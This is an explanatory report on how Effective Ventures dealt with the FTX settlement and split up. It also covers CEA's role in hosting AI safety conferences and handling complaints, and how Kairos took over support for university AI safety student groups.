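The estate might have pursued separate organisations less aggressively, however. A commenter named Jason pointed out below Robinson's announcement that most of the estate's other possible claims against grant recipients were much smaller than its claim against EV. He expected the estate to be less willing to pursue them with lawyers who charged around $2,000 an hour, and thought it might offer those recipients better terms. He had no inside information, but his reasoning is plausible. If he was right, putting many grants into one charity made that charity a more attractive target.

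The effect of sharing a legal entity was clearest for projects that had received little or nothing from FTX. They still had to follow the communications policy, wait for overstretched trustees and lawyers, and work inside a charity under investigation. They seem to have lost mainly time and freedom to act, since the settlement did not draw on donations meant for other work.

### When the risk cancels the saving

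To weigh the savings from a shared entity against the risk, suppose ten projects belong to one charity. Each holds £2 million and saves £40,000 a year by sharing administration, for a total of £400,000 a year. Then somebody wins a £20 million claim over something one project did. As a separate charity, that project could have lost only its own £2 million. The shared charity would lose all £20 million, so sharing would cost the group an extra £18 million.

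Sharing stops being worthwhile when the expected extra loss each year equals the yearly saving:

p × £18,000,000 = £400,000, so p ≈ 2.2 per cent

Here p is the yearly probability that any of the ten projects attracts such a claim. At 2.2 per cent, the group would expect one claim in about 45 years. If the projects are equally risky and independent, that means a 0.22 per cent chance a year for each. A project leader could easily regard a risk that small as negligible, even though the ten risks together would cancel the group's saving.

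The result depends heavily on the size of the claim:

| Claim | Loss if separate | Loss if shared | Extra loss | Yearly probability that cancels the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | £2 million | £2 million | None | None |
| £5 million | £2 million | £5 million | £3 million | 13.3 per cent |
| £10 million | £2 million | £10 million | £8 million | 5.0 per cent |
| £20 million | £2 million | £20 million | £18 million | 2.2 per cent |

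A claim of £2 million or less costs the group the same whether or not its projects share a legal entity. Sharing one may even help the project at fault, because the others can contribute to the payment and keep it running.

These figures leave out the disruption that EV's projects experienced. If a £5 million claim also cost each of the other nine projects £200,000 in legal fees and lost staff time, the extra loss would rise from £3 million to £4.8 million. The probability of a claim needed to cancel the saving would then fall from 13.3 to 8.3 per cent.

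The saving may also be smaller than it looks. Jeff Kaufman, another commenter on the announcement, thought that EV's projects gained very little from sharing a legal entity because they had operated so independently. If only three of the ten invented projects are small enough to save £40,000 each, the total saving is £120,000, and a 0.7 per cent yearly chance of the £20 million claim is enough to outweigh it.

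Other considerations favour sharing. Courts may protect gifts that donors restricted to other projects, which would reduce the extra loss. If all ten projects had taken money from the same bankrupt donor, separate charities might each have faced a claim. EV has not published an estimate of its savings, so nobody can do this calculation properly for EV.

### Whether fiscal sponsorship can work

Robinson thinks fiscal sponsorship can be good if the sponsor does it correctly. Even during the crisis, some project leaders told him joining EV had been the right choice, and outside organisations kept asking to join. But he thought starting a new sponsor would be better than reforming EV.

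He would want a new sponsor to decide how much risk it will accept and tell projects before they join. EV never did this. Some of its projects made grants, some depended on publicity and others hardly needed any. When EV tightened its rules after FTX, the compromise made projects unhappy in different ways. It also surprised them, because nobody had told them what to expect.

Robinson also recommends building up management and legal staff before a crisis. EV had grown to around a dozen projects with systems designed for a much smaller charity. It then had to write policies and hire lawyers at short notice, which cost far more than doing it earlier would have. He thought that a new sponsor might be able to avoid having two parallel boards and chief executives, as EV did, and that advisory boards for individual projects would have been worth trying if EV had continued.

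In his comments on Robinson's announcement, Jason went further and argued that sponsorship should be the sponsor's main job, and that its trustees should be people with the time and skill to supervise projects, rather than some of the most prominent people in EA. He also thought that EV had combined projects that should have been separate. CEA's work on complaints creates legal risk, which EA Funds and Giving What We Can need to avoid because they pass on large sums of other people's money. The same problem could arise at a sponsor that accepts only AI safety projects, because a student fellowship, a grant-maker and a group that publicly criticises AI companies have different legal risks.

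Someone else asked why the arrangement would fail at EV if it works at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Jason replied that groups like Alphabet usually put each business into its own company, which limits how far a legal claim against one can spread to the rest. He doubted that EV could copy this, because the projects would have to be so independent of EV that they would lose most of the benefits of centralisation.

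### The break-up

EV UK's trustees decided in November 2023 to spin out all their projects. Robinson announced the plan for both charities on 13 December, together with the settlement, and expected it to take one to two years. Rob Gledhill, who later became EV UK's chief executive, replied to speculation that the regulator, the Charity Commission, was behind the decision. He said the Commission had not encouraged it and that EV was not trying to pre-empt anything the Commission might do.

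Most of the projects wanted to leave. *Announcing our plan to become an independent organisation* says that 80,000 Hours investigated the idea in May 2023 and had considered it at various points over the previous three years, so its interest probably began before FTX collapsed. 80,000 Hours wanted governance that fitted its purpose and operations designed for its own staff. It also wanted less exposure to other organisations' financial, legal and reputational problems, which is the only one of the three reasons with an obvious connection to FTX.

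80,000 Hours completed its spin-out on 31 March 2025, more than fifteen months after the announcement. It set up a British non-profit company, which runs the website, podcast, job board and advice service, and a British charity, which receives donations and owns the intellectual property. 80,000 Hours reported more control over its systems and staff benefits, but did not expect the spin-out to change its programmes.

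80,000 Hours still has personal ties to EV and CEA through its new boards. Anna Weldon, CEA's chief operating officer and a former member of EV's board, sits on both boards. The charity's other two trustees were EV's general counsel, who was about to move to CEA, and the chief operating officer of Longview. These appointments gave the boards people who already understood the organisation. A claim against CEA should no longer put 80,000 Hours' money at risk, but some of these people will still have to deal with conflicts of interest between the two organisations.

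CEA was EV's largest project and expected its spin-out to take longer. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *CEA is spinning out of Effective Ventures* estimates 12 to 24 months for setting up legal structures, hiring staff, and dealing with visas and intellectual property. CEA also had to build its own operations team, with new jobs in finance, law and staff support. Robinson became CEA's chief executive in early 2024 while still running EV US. He wanted a separate chief executive for EV US, partly to avoid conflicts of interest, but a long search found nobody with enough knowledge of both EA and operations.

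About two years later, CEA's move was still unfinished. The trustees' report that Effective Ventures signed on 29 January 2026 gives completion dates for GovAI, Forethought, 80,000 Hours and Non-Trivial, but not for CEA. EA Funds was preparing to merge with CEA as part of leaving Effective Ventures. The trustees expected to complete the whole process "in the coming year", but said the exact timeline was uncertain.

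EV has not published a total cost for the spin-outs. The projects needed new staff and legal work, and they lost the economies of scale of a shared operations team. The organisations that left also had to duplicate some work, such as setting up boards and policies, although EV let them use its own policies as a starting point.

### What remains in 2026

EV UK does not plan to take on any new projects. Effective Ventures (2024) expected the charity to wind down "in 2025 or beyond", and a year later the trustees changed this to "in 2026 or beyond". They no longer prepare the accounts on the assumption that the charity will continue.

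One of the trustees' last large tasks was to sell Wytham Abbey. The project had closed by mid-2024, and they first tried to sell the house for what EV had paid in 2022. On the advice of valuers, they reduced the price significantly and recorded a loss of £8.6 million on the property. They sold it for £6 million in November 2025.

EV UK still got most of its funding from Open Philanthropy in the year to June 2025, and it listed the loss of major donors among its main risks. Projects that leave EV UK but keep the same funder still face that risk.

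The charity still formally exists. The Charity Commission's *Charity overview Effective Ventures Foundation* still lists Giving What We Can and 80,000 Hours as examples of the charity's projects, although both have left.

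## CEA as a host for AI safety events and complaints

People in AI safety could ask CEA to do more for them instead of founding a "CEA for AI safety", since CEA already has a conference team and a complaints team. CEA devoted one large conference to catastrophic risks in 2024, runs a summit for AI safety leaders, and has considered taking on more complaints from the AI safety community. It also supported AI safety student groups before Kairos took on that work.

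### The 2023 working group

In March 2023, four months after FTX went bankrupt, Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy convened a working group on how the EA movement should recruit. People in EA had been debating whether to spend less on introducing newcomers to effective altruism and more on introducing them to particular causes. Berger invited three colleagues, including Claire Zabel and James Snowden. He also invited Max Dalton and Nicole Ross from CEA, Niel Bowerman from 80,000 Hours, and William MacAskill, who suggested the same year that AI safety should have its own movement.

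The members exchanged memos and gathered a little evidence on how FTX's collapse had affected opinions of EA. They met only twice, partly because they struggled to find disagreements that would change anyone's decisions. Eight people, apparently Berger and the seven he had invited, then filled in an anonymous survey. Most questions used a scale from 0 (strongly disagree) to 10 (strongly agree), with 5 as neutral.

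| Proposal | Answers |
|---|---|
| Shift outreach from EA towards single causes (5 means no change) | Mostly 6 to 8, with one 3 |
| Replace at least one EA Global with a conference on existential or AI risk | 7 to 9, with a mean of 7.9 |
| Stop running EA Global, at least in its current form | 1 to 3 |
| Run only cause-specific conferences | Three people from 6 to 9, five from 1 to 4 |
| Rename the EA Forum without "EA" | Three people from 6 to 8, five from 1 to 4 |
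| Have Open Philanthropy fund promising AI safety community projects generously | Seven people from 7 to 9, one neutral |

Three members wanted CEA to run only cause-specific conferences, but nobody wanted it to stop running EA Global. Those three presumably thought EA Global was better than no conference.

The mean of 7.9 comes from only eight people and measures how much they liked the idea, not how well it would work. Much of their enthusiasm was for running a conference on AI or existential risk as an experiment, because they expected to learn something from it. They disagreed more about whether it should become permanent. Half of them worked for one funder, and none represented local organisers or AI safety researchers with no link to EA.

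The survey was more useful as a forecast, because several members of the working group had a say over CEA's conferences or the grants that paid for them. But the group doesn't deserve all the credit, because before it met, Open Philanthropy's team for growing the longtermist community was already planning to put a larger share of its money into single causes.

An organiser from EA NYC worried about what such a shift would do to existing organisations. CEA could add conferences on existential risk to its programme, or funders could replace bodies like CEA with new ones that avoided the EA name. The organiser feared that replacing them would waste infrastructure and knowledge built over years. CEA's events team would probably run an existential-risk conference better than a new organisation would, and an established city group would also have advantages over a new one devoted to a single cause.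 The organiser wanted the people who run such groups to join these discussions too, since they meet hundreds of newcomers in person.

CEA's later accounts support the point about experience, which a new organisation would have to gain at its funders' expense. According to *Update on EA Global costs and 2024 CEA events team*, CEA's events team spent $1.7 million on the venue and catering for its 2023 London conference, which had about 1,500 attendees. The next year it spent $800,000 for about 1,400. It had found cheaper venues, negotiated harder and hired someone to do production work it had previously contracted out.

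### One conference on catastrophic risks

CEA chose its February 2024 conference in the San Francisco Bay Area for the experiment and gave it the theme of "global catastrophic risks", mainly AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war. It did so partly because most of its funding came from donors who wanted to build up work on these risks, and most of the events team also favoured this work. Earlier Bay Area conferences had also attracted so many AI safety people that those working on other causes found few colleagues there.

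The organisers kept the EA Global name because a new brand would have needed its own application system, which seemed like a lot of work for a trial. They also doubted that a conference called "GCRs Global" would attract anyone who would not already come to EA Global, because hardly anyone outside EA thinks of global catastrophic risks as a single field. They were more optimistic about a conference on AI safety alone, but they expected to need an AI safety organisation as a partner because they were not AI experts and had no authority in the field.

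This weakens the New York organiser's argument. CEA's staff knew how to book a venue and arrange thousands of meetings, but they did not think they could decide on their own what an AI safety conference should contain.

When CEA announced the plan, one organiser of EA community work called it "quite corrosive" to the goal of a broad movement and wanted sister organisations to handle single causes. An animal advocate disagreed and wanted more specialised events. The advocate wrote that conversations between strangers at EA Global often stall once one says "animals" and the other says "AI". This person saw EA Global as three or four barely related conferences in one building, and thought local groups could introduce people to other causes more cheaply because they wouldn't have to fly anyone in.

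Lorenz, Burduk and Isobel P (2024), in *Review of EA Global Bay Area 2024 (Global Catastrophic Risks)*, reported that 820 people attended and 184 answered the feedback survey. The table compares their average answers with those from the previous year.

| Measure | Bay Area 2024 | Bay Area 2023 | All EA Globals in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of recommending the event, out of 10 | 8.78 | 8.54 | 8.70 |
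| Meetings booked per person | 6.73 | 5.26 | 5.24 |
| New connections | 9.05 | 11.5 | 9.72 |
| Connections that might help the person's work | 4.15 | 4.8 | 4.09 |

People booked more meetings but made fewer new connections, perhaps because more of them already knew each other. Overall, the numbers look like those of an ordinary EA Global. Two other questions were directly about the theme. Of the respondents, 37 per cent found the event more valuable than a standard EA Global, 9 per cent found it less valuable, and 20 per cent had never been to one. About 90 per cent thought they would probably have come even without the theme. If the respondents were typical, only about 80 of the 820 attendees would have had a 50 per cent chance or less of coming to an ordinary EA Global.

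The theme seems to have made the conference somewhat more useful to people who would have come anyway. But fewer than a quarter of attendees answered, and people who disliked the theme may have stayed at home. The event also could not show whether the EA name was keeping people away, because it still used that name. A commenter on the review suggested an AI safety conference without EA branding for this reason, and also found the event too focused on AI compared with the other risks.

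CEA dropped the theme for the 2025 Bay Area conference, explaining that most attendees would have come to a general event and that it was now focusing on "principles-first" community building. The attendance figure is a reasonable argument that the conference didn't need the theme to attract people. But it is little evidence of how much attendees valued the theme, and respondents had favoured it by about four to one.

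The strategic reason probably mattered more. *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes the principles-first approach as Robinson's first major strategic decision as CEA's chief executive, and says the board had been open to other directions when it was hiring. With a different chief executive, CEA might have held more conferences like the 2024 one. This is a weakness of relying on CEA as a host, because people in AI safety have no control over its strategy, and a change made for good reasons elsewhere in EA can end a programme they liked.

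### What CEA still runs

CEA's conferences still covered AI safety after the theme was dropped. For its general London conference in 2024, CEA expected most attendees to be working on AI or other catastrophic risks and planned to give these subjects about half the programme. MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics and risks of AI, sent eight people to EA Global in London in May 2026 (MIT FutureTech, 2026). They met staff from the World Bank, the British government's AI institute and Epoch, which tracks trends in AI. CEA reports that 28 per cent more people attended at least one EA Global in 2025 than in 2024.

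CEA's follow-up surveys give examples of what such meetings lead to. At the catastrophic-risks conference, a law professor met a state legislator, and the two began working on a bill about liability for AI. Another attendee heard there about a research fellowship and later joined it. Attendees at general conferences told similar stories. At EA Global in London that year, somebody from a European think tank discussed plans for a response on the EU's AI Act with people from AI companies and safety organisations. Only about 5 to 10 per cent of attendees answer these surveys, and CEA picked the stories as illustrations, so we can't tell from them which kind of conference works better.

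CEA also runs a smaller, invitation-only event, the Summit on Existential Security, for researchers, funders and decision-makers who work on existential risk. Attendance grew from 168 in 2023 to 213 in 2024, and the summit took place again in 2026. Before the 2026 summit, the organisers surveyed attendees about the level of risk and where the field should put its effort. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines, and resource allocation* (2026) reports the answers of the 59 who agreed to publication. For example, 43 of them wanted more effort on the danger that people will use AI to seize power.

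A reader named Jan objected to presenting this as the opinion of the field's leaders. He thought CEA had chosen guests who largely shared the outlook of a few places, including Trajan House, its own Oxford office, and who represented perhaps 30 per cent of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk. The organisers had also recommended memos by prominent people that argued for more work on AI-enabled takeover. One organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which memos were most prominent and that many guests had probably already made up their minds, but accepted Jan's description of the guest list as fair for an event about existential risk.

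Another reader listed five groups that Jan's description left out: people around MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study the social and political side of AI safety, and people around Anthropic. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented.

The host of a closed meeting of leaders has to decide who counts as a leader. A new AI safety organisation would face the same problem and might well start with the same contacts. CEA is still in a more awkward position, because its guest list gives critics a reason to see the summit as EA's view of AI safety. A host with roots in machine-learning research would also be biased, though its bias would at least differ from CEA's.

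CEA's "partner-led" events programme also came close to combining CEA's skills with someone else's authority. It gave logistical help to experts who had a clear idea for an event but not the time or experience to run it. An AI safety organisation could have planned a conference this way under its own name. CEA paused the programme in 2024 to focus on its core events and on hiring, as we would expect from Nash's argument about first priorities.

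### Conferences outside CEA

By then other organisations were running AI safety conferences. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, holds a series of Alignment Workshops for researchers from universities and companies. Its *Past Events* list includes one in Seoul in July 2026 and earlier ones in London, Vienna and Singapore. In May 2026, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held another workshop, on ways to verify how AI is being developed, alongside a large computer-security conference in San Francisco. This is close to what Barnes wanted, which was for AI safety to grow among people who already work in technical fields. Security researchers were already in town for the conference and did not need to take an interest in EA first.

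The case for a separate name is clearest in Washington. CEA considered holding an EA Global there in 2024, but some people working in the city worried that it would draw unwanted attention to their work, partly because EA had a bad reputation in some political circles. The next year, FAR.AI held a two-day conference in Washington with the RAND Corporation and two other think tanks. *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025) reports more than 150 participants, including policymakers, and a programme that covered export controls on chips and data centre security. Some of them might also have come to an EA conference, but a congressional aide could attend this one for work without having to explain effective altruism. FAR.AI plans a European version in Brussels in February 2027.

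Other events serve a country or a university. Zurich AI Safety Day attracted over 200 people and more than 20 organisations in 2025. In *Save the date* (2026), its organisers report an average rating of 4.6 out of 5 and plan a two-day successor for more than 300 people in November 2026. AI Safety New Zealand advertised its 2026 conference as a way to connect universities, government and business, and to help people move into the field. The Stanford Center for AI Safety's *News & Events* lists annual meetings in 2024, 2025 and October 2026. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, holds an annual conference.

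These events suggest that the New York organiser was too pessimistic about newcomers, at least for conferences of a few hundred people. One reason is that smaller conferences are easier and cheaper to host. The few venues in a big American or British city that can hold an EA Global usually require organisers to use expensive in-house catering. Venues for 200 to 600 people are much easier to find, and universities often rent them out cheaply. In 2024, CEA's smaller EAGx conferences cost about $580 per person after ticket income, compared with about $1,300 for EA Global. CEA's experience is therefore most useful for conferences of a thousand people, which the independent organisers have mostly not tried to run.

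It is harder to say whether these events reach people whom CEA would have missed. The Zurich organisers, for example, advertised their event on the EA Forum. Organisers could ask attendees whether they had been to an EA event before and whether they would have come to this one under the EA name. CEA asked a similar question about its theme in 2024, but the answers would be more informative from a conference with a different name.

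### Complaints about people in AI safety

Since 2015 people in EA have been able to report harassment, dishonesty or other harmful behaviour to CEA's community health team. The team can advise them, speak to the person concerned, warn other EA organisations or keep someone out of CEA's events. McCormick (2023) announced in *Community Health & Special Projects* that the team was considering leaving CEA, Effective Ventures or both, and putting more of its effort into AI safety. The AI safety work could include investigating concerns about individuals in the field, looking after the well-being of people working in it, and helping organisations plan together for a crisis.

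A member of the team soon regretted calling this a "pivot", because the word made it sound bigger than intended, but still defended the idea. AI safety was attracting a lot of money and power. Many of its organisations were new, had little experience of such problems and might repeat mistakes that EA had already made. A few people in the field had also asked the team to pay it more attention.

One commenter asked what the team could do about someone who worked in AI safety but had no connection with EA. Its most obvious sanction is a ban from CEA events, which would have little effect on someone who never attends them. The commenter also expected EA to be blamed for misconduct that CEA had little power to prevent, because outsiders often regard CEA as the movement's main organisation. The proposal would be more attractive if the team left CEA and Effective Ventures, and more so if the AI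 safety work were separated further.

The team accepted that it would have fewer powers in AI safety, but thought the problem might be important enough to make up for this. The two communities overlapped a great deal, and some people outside EA might welcome advice from experienced staff even if nobody could force them to take it. That seems right for an organisation that wants help writing a complaints policy, but much less convincing for a dispute in which the accused person has no reason to cooperate.

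Another commenter was more worried about reputations. If the same team handled complaints for both communities, one bad decision, or even a correct but controversial one, could cause trouble in both. At the time, outside investigators were examining how the team had responded to reports of sexual misconduct by a prominent person in EA. The commenter thought the underlying problem was that AI safety had no coordinating committee for field-building, which would naturally have handled complaints. A separate body would be less efficient but would let each community develop its own norms, and the commenter said this was "one of those areas where it is better not to skimp".

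A third objection was that the team already had too much to do. It had not prevented the previous year's disasters, so this commenter wanted it to focus on the biggest risks to EA instead of adding new subjects. The team answered that it covered a wide range of subjects because nobody knows where the next big risk will come from.

The hardest problem is the team's links with funders. Some of its members advised EA Funds on grants, and one commenter imagined an applicant who had accidentally made somebody uncomfortable at a conference. If the team passed this on, the applicant might lose a grant without knowing why. In AI safety, where a few funders support much of the work, that could end a career. But these links also give the team much of its power. In a comment on *Closing notes on Nonlinear investigation*, a manager on the team agreed that it was not "the EA police" but said that it regularly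 used what it knew when advising on other people's decisions. A fully independent complaints body for AI safety would have a smaller conflict of interest, but it would also have less influence unless funders and conference organisers agreed to listen to it.

The team was still part of CEA in September 2024, when Wise, Low and Darnell (2024) introduced themselves as its community liaisons in *Contact people for the EA community*. They invite reports about people and organisations "in EA", which plainly covers an AI safety researcher's complaint about something that happened at EA Global. Someone who works in AI safety but has no connection to EA can complain to an employer or an event's organisers. It is unclear whether any one body takes such complaints for the whole field in 2026, or how many of them CEA's team accepts.

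The growth of independent conferences makes this question more pressing. Suppose CEA bars a man from EA Global after several women report that he harassed them, and he then applies to an AI safety conference run by a university group. CEA's team may warn other EA organisations about him, but the university group may not be one of them, and its organisers may not think to ask. They would probably find out only if he harassed someone else and that person told them.

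## Kairos and the AI safety student groups

CEA also supported AI safety student groups until 2024, when that work moved to a new organisation called Kairos. Kairos is the closest thing so far to a "CEA for AI safety" that came out of CEA. It began as one job on CEA's groups team and took over one of CEA's programmes when it left. It now advises and funds student groups that have no formal link to effective altruism. Kairos (2026) reported raising $50 million for two years, which is more per year than CEA's operations cost in 2025.

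### Why students started separate groups

The number of university AI safety groups grew from almost none to about 70 in the few years before October 2024. Many of them began inside EA student groups. Both kinds of group usually start newcomers on an introductory course, but the AI safety course leaves out most of the philosophy and the other causes.

The organiser who compared the two kinds of group in 2023 had helped set up MIT's AI safety group. For a similar amount of publicity, MIT's AI safety courses and events drew about five times as many applications as the EA ones. About two dozen students who had excelled in international competitions or had significant research experience joined the AI safety activities, while very few joined the EA ones. Graduate students and professors also took more interest in the AI safety activities.

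The organiser suggested several explanations. Someone who is good at machine learning can see at once why a course on AI might be useful, without first accepting a general theory about doing good. Running the group also teaches its organisers about AI, which helps them if they later want to do research or policy work. And a group that hires a large venue or pays its organisers has less need to justify the expense if it does not call itself altruistic.

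But applications are an early sign, and the organiser admitted that the groups were too new to show whether members would go on to do useful work. The gap was probably smaller at other universities, since MIT has unusually many technical students. The organiser also thought that AI safety groups had paid less attention to careful reasoning than EA groups had, and that introducing it felt slightly unnatural.

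Gledhill, who received comments from CEA's groups team, argued for keeping EA groups as well. The question of how to do the most good attracts some talented people who would never join an AI group. If all the best organisers chose AI safety, EA groups would fade or disappear. Gledhill also wanted some of the people making decisions about AI in a crisis to have thought hard about which catastrophes would permanently damage humanity's future.

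One of Gledhill's arguments for having both was that it would help with a fault in EA itself. After FTX collapsed, people in EA worried that they trusted one another too easily. Gledhill thought this would be less of a problem if effective altruists were a large minority of the people working on the most important problems, rather than an overwhelming majority. AI safety groups that recruit outside EA would help bring that about.

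A reader objected that Gledhill seemed to value EA groups mainly as a way to find people for AI safety, and asked why anybody would fund general EA groups if that was the aim. The reader added that groups also help people who have already changed careers keep to their plans, especially when their new colleagues have different values.

These arguments are compatible with the case for AI safety groups, because none of them requires students to learn about AI in an EA group. The practical difficulty is finding organisers, since a university with two keen and capable students may have to choose between one good group and two weak ones.

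Organisers of AI safety groups have tended to want some distance from EA. At a retreat in August 2024, about 15 of them voted on a list of claims about running a group. Nine disagreed that it was fine to hold social events jointly with the university's EA group, and three or four agreed. In discussion they were less sure that groups should actively distance themselves from EA. Some feared that each label would put off people who liked the other. Others thought the two groups motivated each other, particularly when they shared organisers. One suggested compromise was to hold occasional joint events. The voters had all chosen to organise AI safety groups, so they are not a neutral sample, but they had first-hand experience of the problem.

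### What to call a group and how to present it

Agustín Covarrubias, whom CEA had hired to support these groups, wrote a guide for their organisers, *Branding AI Safety Groups* (2024). He warned that groups lose people without noticing, because a student who dislikes the website never applies. He described four ways to present a group, each of which appeals more to some people and less to others.

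| Approach | How the group presents itself | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Dark colours, a playful style and signs of hacker culture | Puts off almost everyone else, and may appeal more to men even among computer scientists |
| Institutional | Neutral language, credentials and well-known partners | Lacks energy, and attracts fewer strictly technical people |
| Impact | A warm, welcoming tone and talk of problems or fairness | Puts off people who do not yet think AI safety is a big problem |
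| Broad | A professional style with a strong message about AI's importance | Suits each audience less well than a more specific approach |

A group can combine them, for example by presenting itself broadly but giving its technical and policy courses separate pages in different styles.

Covarrubias also gave examples of failure, loosely based on real groups. In one, an EA group in a large city starts an AI safety course and advertises it to outsiders. Only a few people apply, and all of them are already members of the EA group. He thought the problem was that nothing visible about the course would interest a technical student who did not already know the organisers, not that EA was involved. He advised groups not to hide their links with EA, and to work out what their audience cares about.

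His best evidence that names matter was the jump in applications at groups that had switched from an EA brand to an AI safety one. When a reader asked for data, he said the guide rested mostly on organisers' anecdotes, general marketing knowledge and his own experience. He hoped groups would run proper comparisons. A group could quite easily put up two posters for the same course, one with an EA group's name and one with an AI safety group's, and count the applications from each. A group that changes its name and rewrites its course in the same term can't tell which change brought people in.

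Groups that leave out effective altruism still have to decide how much to say about the danger. At the August retreat, organisers agreed almost unanimously that advertisements should mention catastrophic risks, though most opposed being as frank as possible about their own pessimism. Organisers in Buenos Aires first advertised a general course on AI's effects on society and introduced the worst risks gradually through the readings. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular, though another professor might have felt misled.

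A new name also cannot fix every reputation problem. The researcher Naomi Saphra told Transformer that academics used to be as suspicious of people concerned about existential risk from AI as they would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion". She was describing AI safety people themselves, so a group that dropped "effective altruism" but recruited just as eagerly would probably have met the same reaction.

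### From a job at CEA to a separate organisation

In 2021 CEA said it was not focusing on community building for AI safety. By 2023 its groups team was doing some anyway, because student groups needed help and no organisation specialised in giving it. For two semesters the team piloted a scheme that matched AI safety organisers with experienced mentors, as part of a programme designed for EA groups.

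CEA then created a job for someone to build up this work and move it out of CEA. In December 2023, *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* (Covarrubias, 2023) set out a plan to turn it into an independent organisation within about six months. Covarrubias wanted AI safety groups to be supported as well as EA groups already were. His first projects were a website of advice for organisers and a copy of CEA's mentoring programme, which he called the Fieldbuilder Support Program. To run it, he had to reproduce CEA's application and matching system, find more mentors, and advertise outside EA.

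He also wanted a separate public identity, because CEA's programme was closely associated with EA groups. This might need little more than a name, a logo and a basic website. But he was unsure how much a separate identity mattered. If the best new organisers were mostly people who already knew EA, talking to existing groups might be a better use of time than building a new brand.

Covarrubias considered a wider role coordinating all the organisations that train people for AI safety. He talked to some of them, including MATS and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, and decided not to focus on this because several were already doing it fairly well. His project was therefore much narrower than the coordinating body Nash had described.

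In April 2024 CEA advertised for a co-founder, explaining that a separate organisation could appeal to more people because AI safety groups were "not inherently linked to EA". The new groups had copied most of EA's methods, but CEA reported early signs that some did not transfer perfectly. Covarrubias had learned from experience to be careful about this. At his first EA group, in Chile, he and the other organisers spent a year devising their own methods before realising that other groups' methods worked quite well there too.

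CEA bore much of the early risk. It employed Covarrubias while he planned the new organisation, and offered to pay the second founder, probably $50 to $80 an hour, for work before the spin-off. It could not promise that anyone would fund the project, but it expected to know by mid-July and did not ask candidates to commit before then. A parent organisation can spare new founders some of the financial uncertainty that AI Safety Support's founders faced, even if the new founders plan to leave within months.

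Kairos launched on 25 October 2024, about four months later than first planned. *Introducing Kairos* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2024) announced the launch and presented two programmes. The Fieldbuilder Support Program paired group organisers with paid mentors for three weeks at first and usually for the rest of the semester. In the Supervised Program for Alignment Research (SPAR), people early in their careers work part-time and online with an experienced researcher for three months. SPAR was on its fifth round when Kairos took it over.

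Kairos thus started with two working programmes. CEA had planned the departure before the project grew, so Kairos, unlike Giving What We Can at about the same time, did not have to move years of contracts and donor records. CEA later listed the pilot and its spin-off among the achievements of its university groups team.

### Who funds the groups

Student groups also need money for food, rooms and retreats. Open Philanthropy took over this funding from CEA in 2022, for both EA and AI safety groups. Open Philanthropy's *University Organizer Fellowship* puts the total for 2022 to 2024 at about $6.8 million.

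*Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding* (Rose, 2024) announced in December 2024 that CEA would take back the funding of EA groups. Eli Rose, who worked on the programme, thought Open Philanthropy had been an "okay" home for it but could not be an excellent one, because small grants to students take a lot of attention and his team had many other things to do. CEA already spoke to the organisers regularly and ran their retreats, so it would know much more about how each group was getting on.

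Open Philanthropy kept the AI safety groups for seven more months, then handed them to Kairos in July 2025. It explained that there had been no clear candidate to take them on earlier, but that Kairos now had a strong team and a record of supporting organisers. The table shows how the two kinds of group came to have separate sources of support.

| Period | Money for EA groups | Mentoring for EA groups | Money for AI safety groups | Mentoring for AI safety groups |
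|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to mid-2024 | Open Philanthropy | CEA | Open Philanthropy | CEA |
| Late 2024 | Open Philanthropy | CEA | Open Philanthropy | Kairos |
| First half of 2025 | CEA | CEA | Open Philanthropy | Kairos |
| From July 2025 | CEA | CEA | Kairos | Kairos |

Kairos combined the money and the mentoring in one programme, the Pathfinder Fellowship. Covarrubias and Topaz (2025), in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship*, promised each group an initial $500, then more based on a budget the organiser would draw up with a mentor. Experienced organisers could ask for the money without the mentoring. Kairos expected funding levels and selectivity to stay about the same. It told EA groups to apply to CEA instead.

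Groups without a legal entity would get their money through a fiscal sponsor, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI). Previously an organiser might have received a grant in a personal bank account and had to work out the tax, but now the organiser would get a payment card with a spending limit. The student groups thus gained support separate from that of EA groups, but began to share an administrator.

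Combining money with advice helps because a mentor who talks to an organiser every few weeks can tell whether a larger budget would be useful. But the arrangement could also make organisers less honest, since a student whose meetings have shrunk from 30 people to six may not want to admit it to someone from the organisation that decides next term's funding.

AI safety groups still faced arguments about how they spent money after the split. When Rose announced the transfer of EA groups, he also ended payments to undergraduate organisers of every kind of group. According to Open Philanthropy's surveys, the payments had made organisers noticeably more motivated and led them to work more hours, but other students often disliked the payments. Rose thought that organisers already had enough unusual ideas to explain without also having to justify being paid. He later confirmed that graduate students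 organising AI safety groups could still receive payment, which is less unconventional than paying undergraduates.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, thought this was a mistake. If paying organisers was a good use of money, stopping to look frugal would waste money, and organisers would have to defend a policy that contradicted their group's own principles. Someone replied that Open Philanthropy had not abandoned those principles, because it had counted the effect on reputation against the payments. Another commenter said that an organiser's main task is to attract people, so a payment that puts people off may not be cost-effective even if the organiser works longer hours. The replies seem stronger to me, although another reader suggested a good alternative, which was to keep paying students who could not otherwise afford to organise a group.

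EA groups have since gained another source of help, the Network for EA Support and Training (NEST), which Reardon and Sarah Bluhm founded to build in-person EA communities at universities. Bluhm, like Covarrubias, used to work on CEA's groups team. NEST wants to reach universities including MIT, Harvard and Stanford, which had some of the first large AI safety groups. Students there could soon choose between an EA group and an AI safety group, each supported by its own specialist organisation.

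### Expansion in 2026

Until early 2026 Kairos had three staff and favoured programmes that cost little for each extra participant. An online research project suits this approach, because each extra student mainly needs a mentor and some computing time. In February Kairos changed its strategy. It now thought that AI safety had a greater shortage of "generalists", people who can start and run projects, than of researchers.

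Kairos launched Generator, a residency for generalists, with Constellation. It also took over the Global Challenges Project, a series of short residential workshops for people considering careers in AI safety or biosecurity. Kairos came to think such workshops were the best way it knew to get someone who already understood the problem to start working on it full-time. It expected to hold six between June and November, with about 30 people at each.

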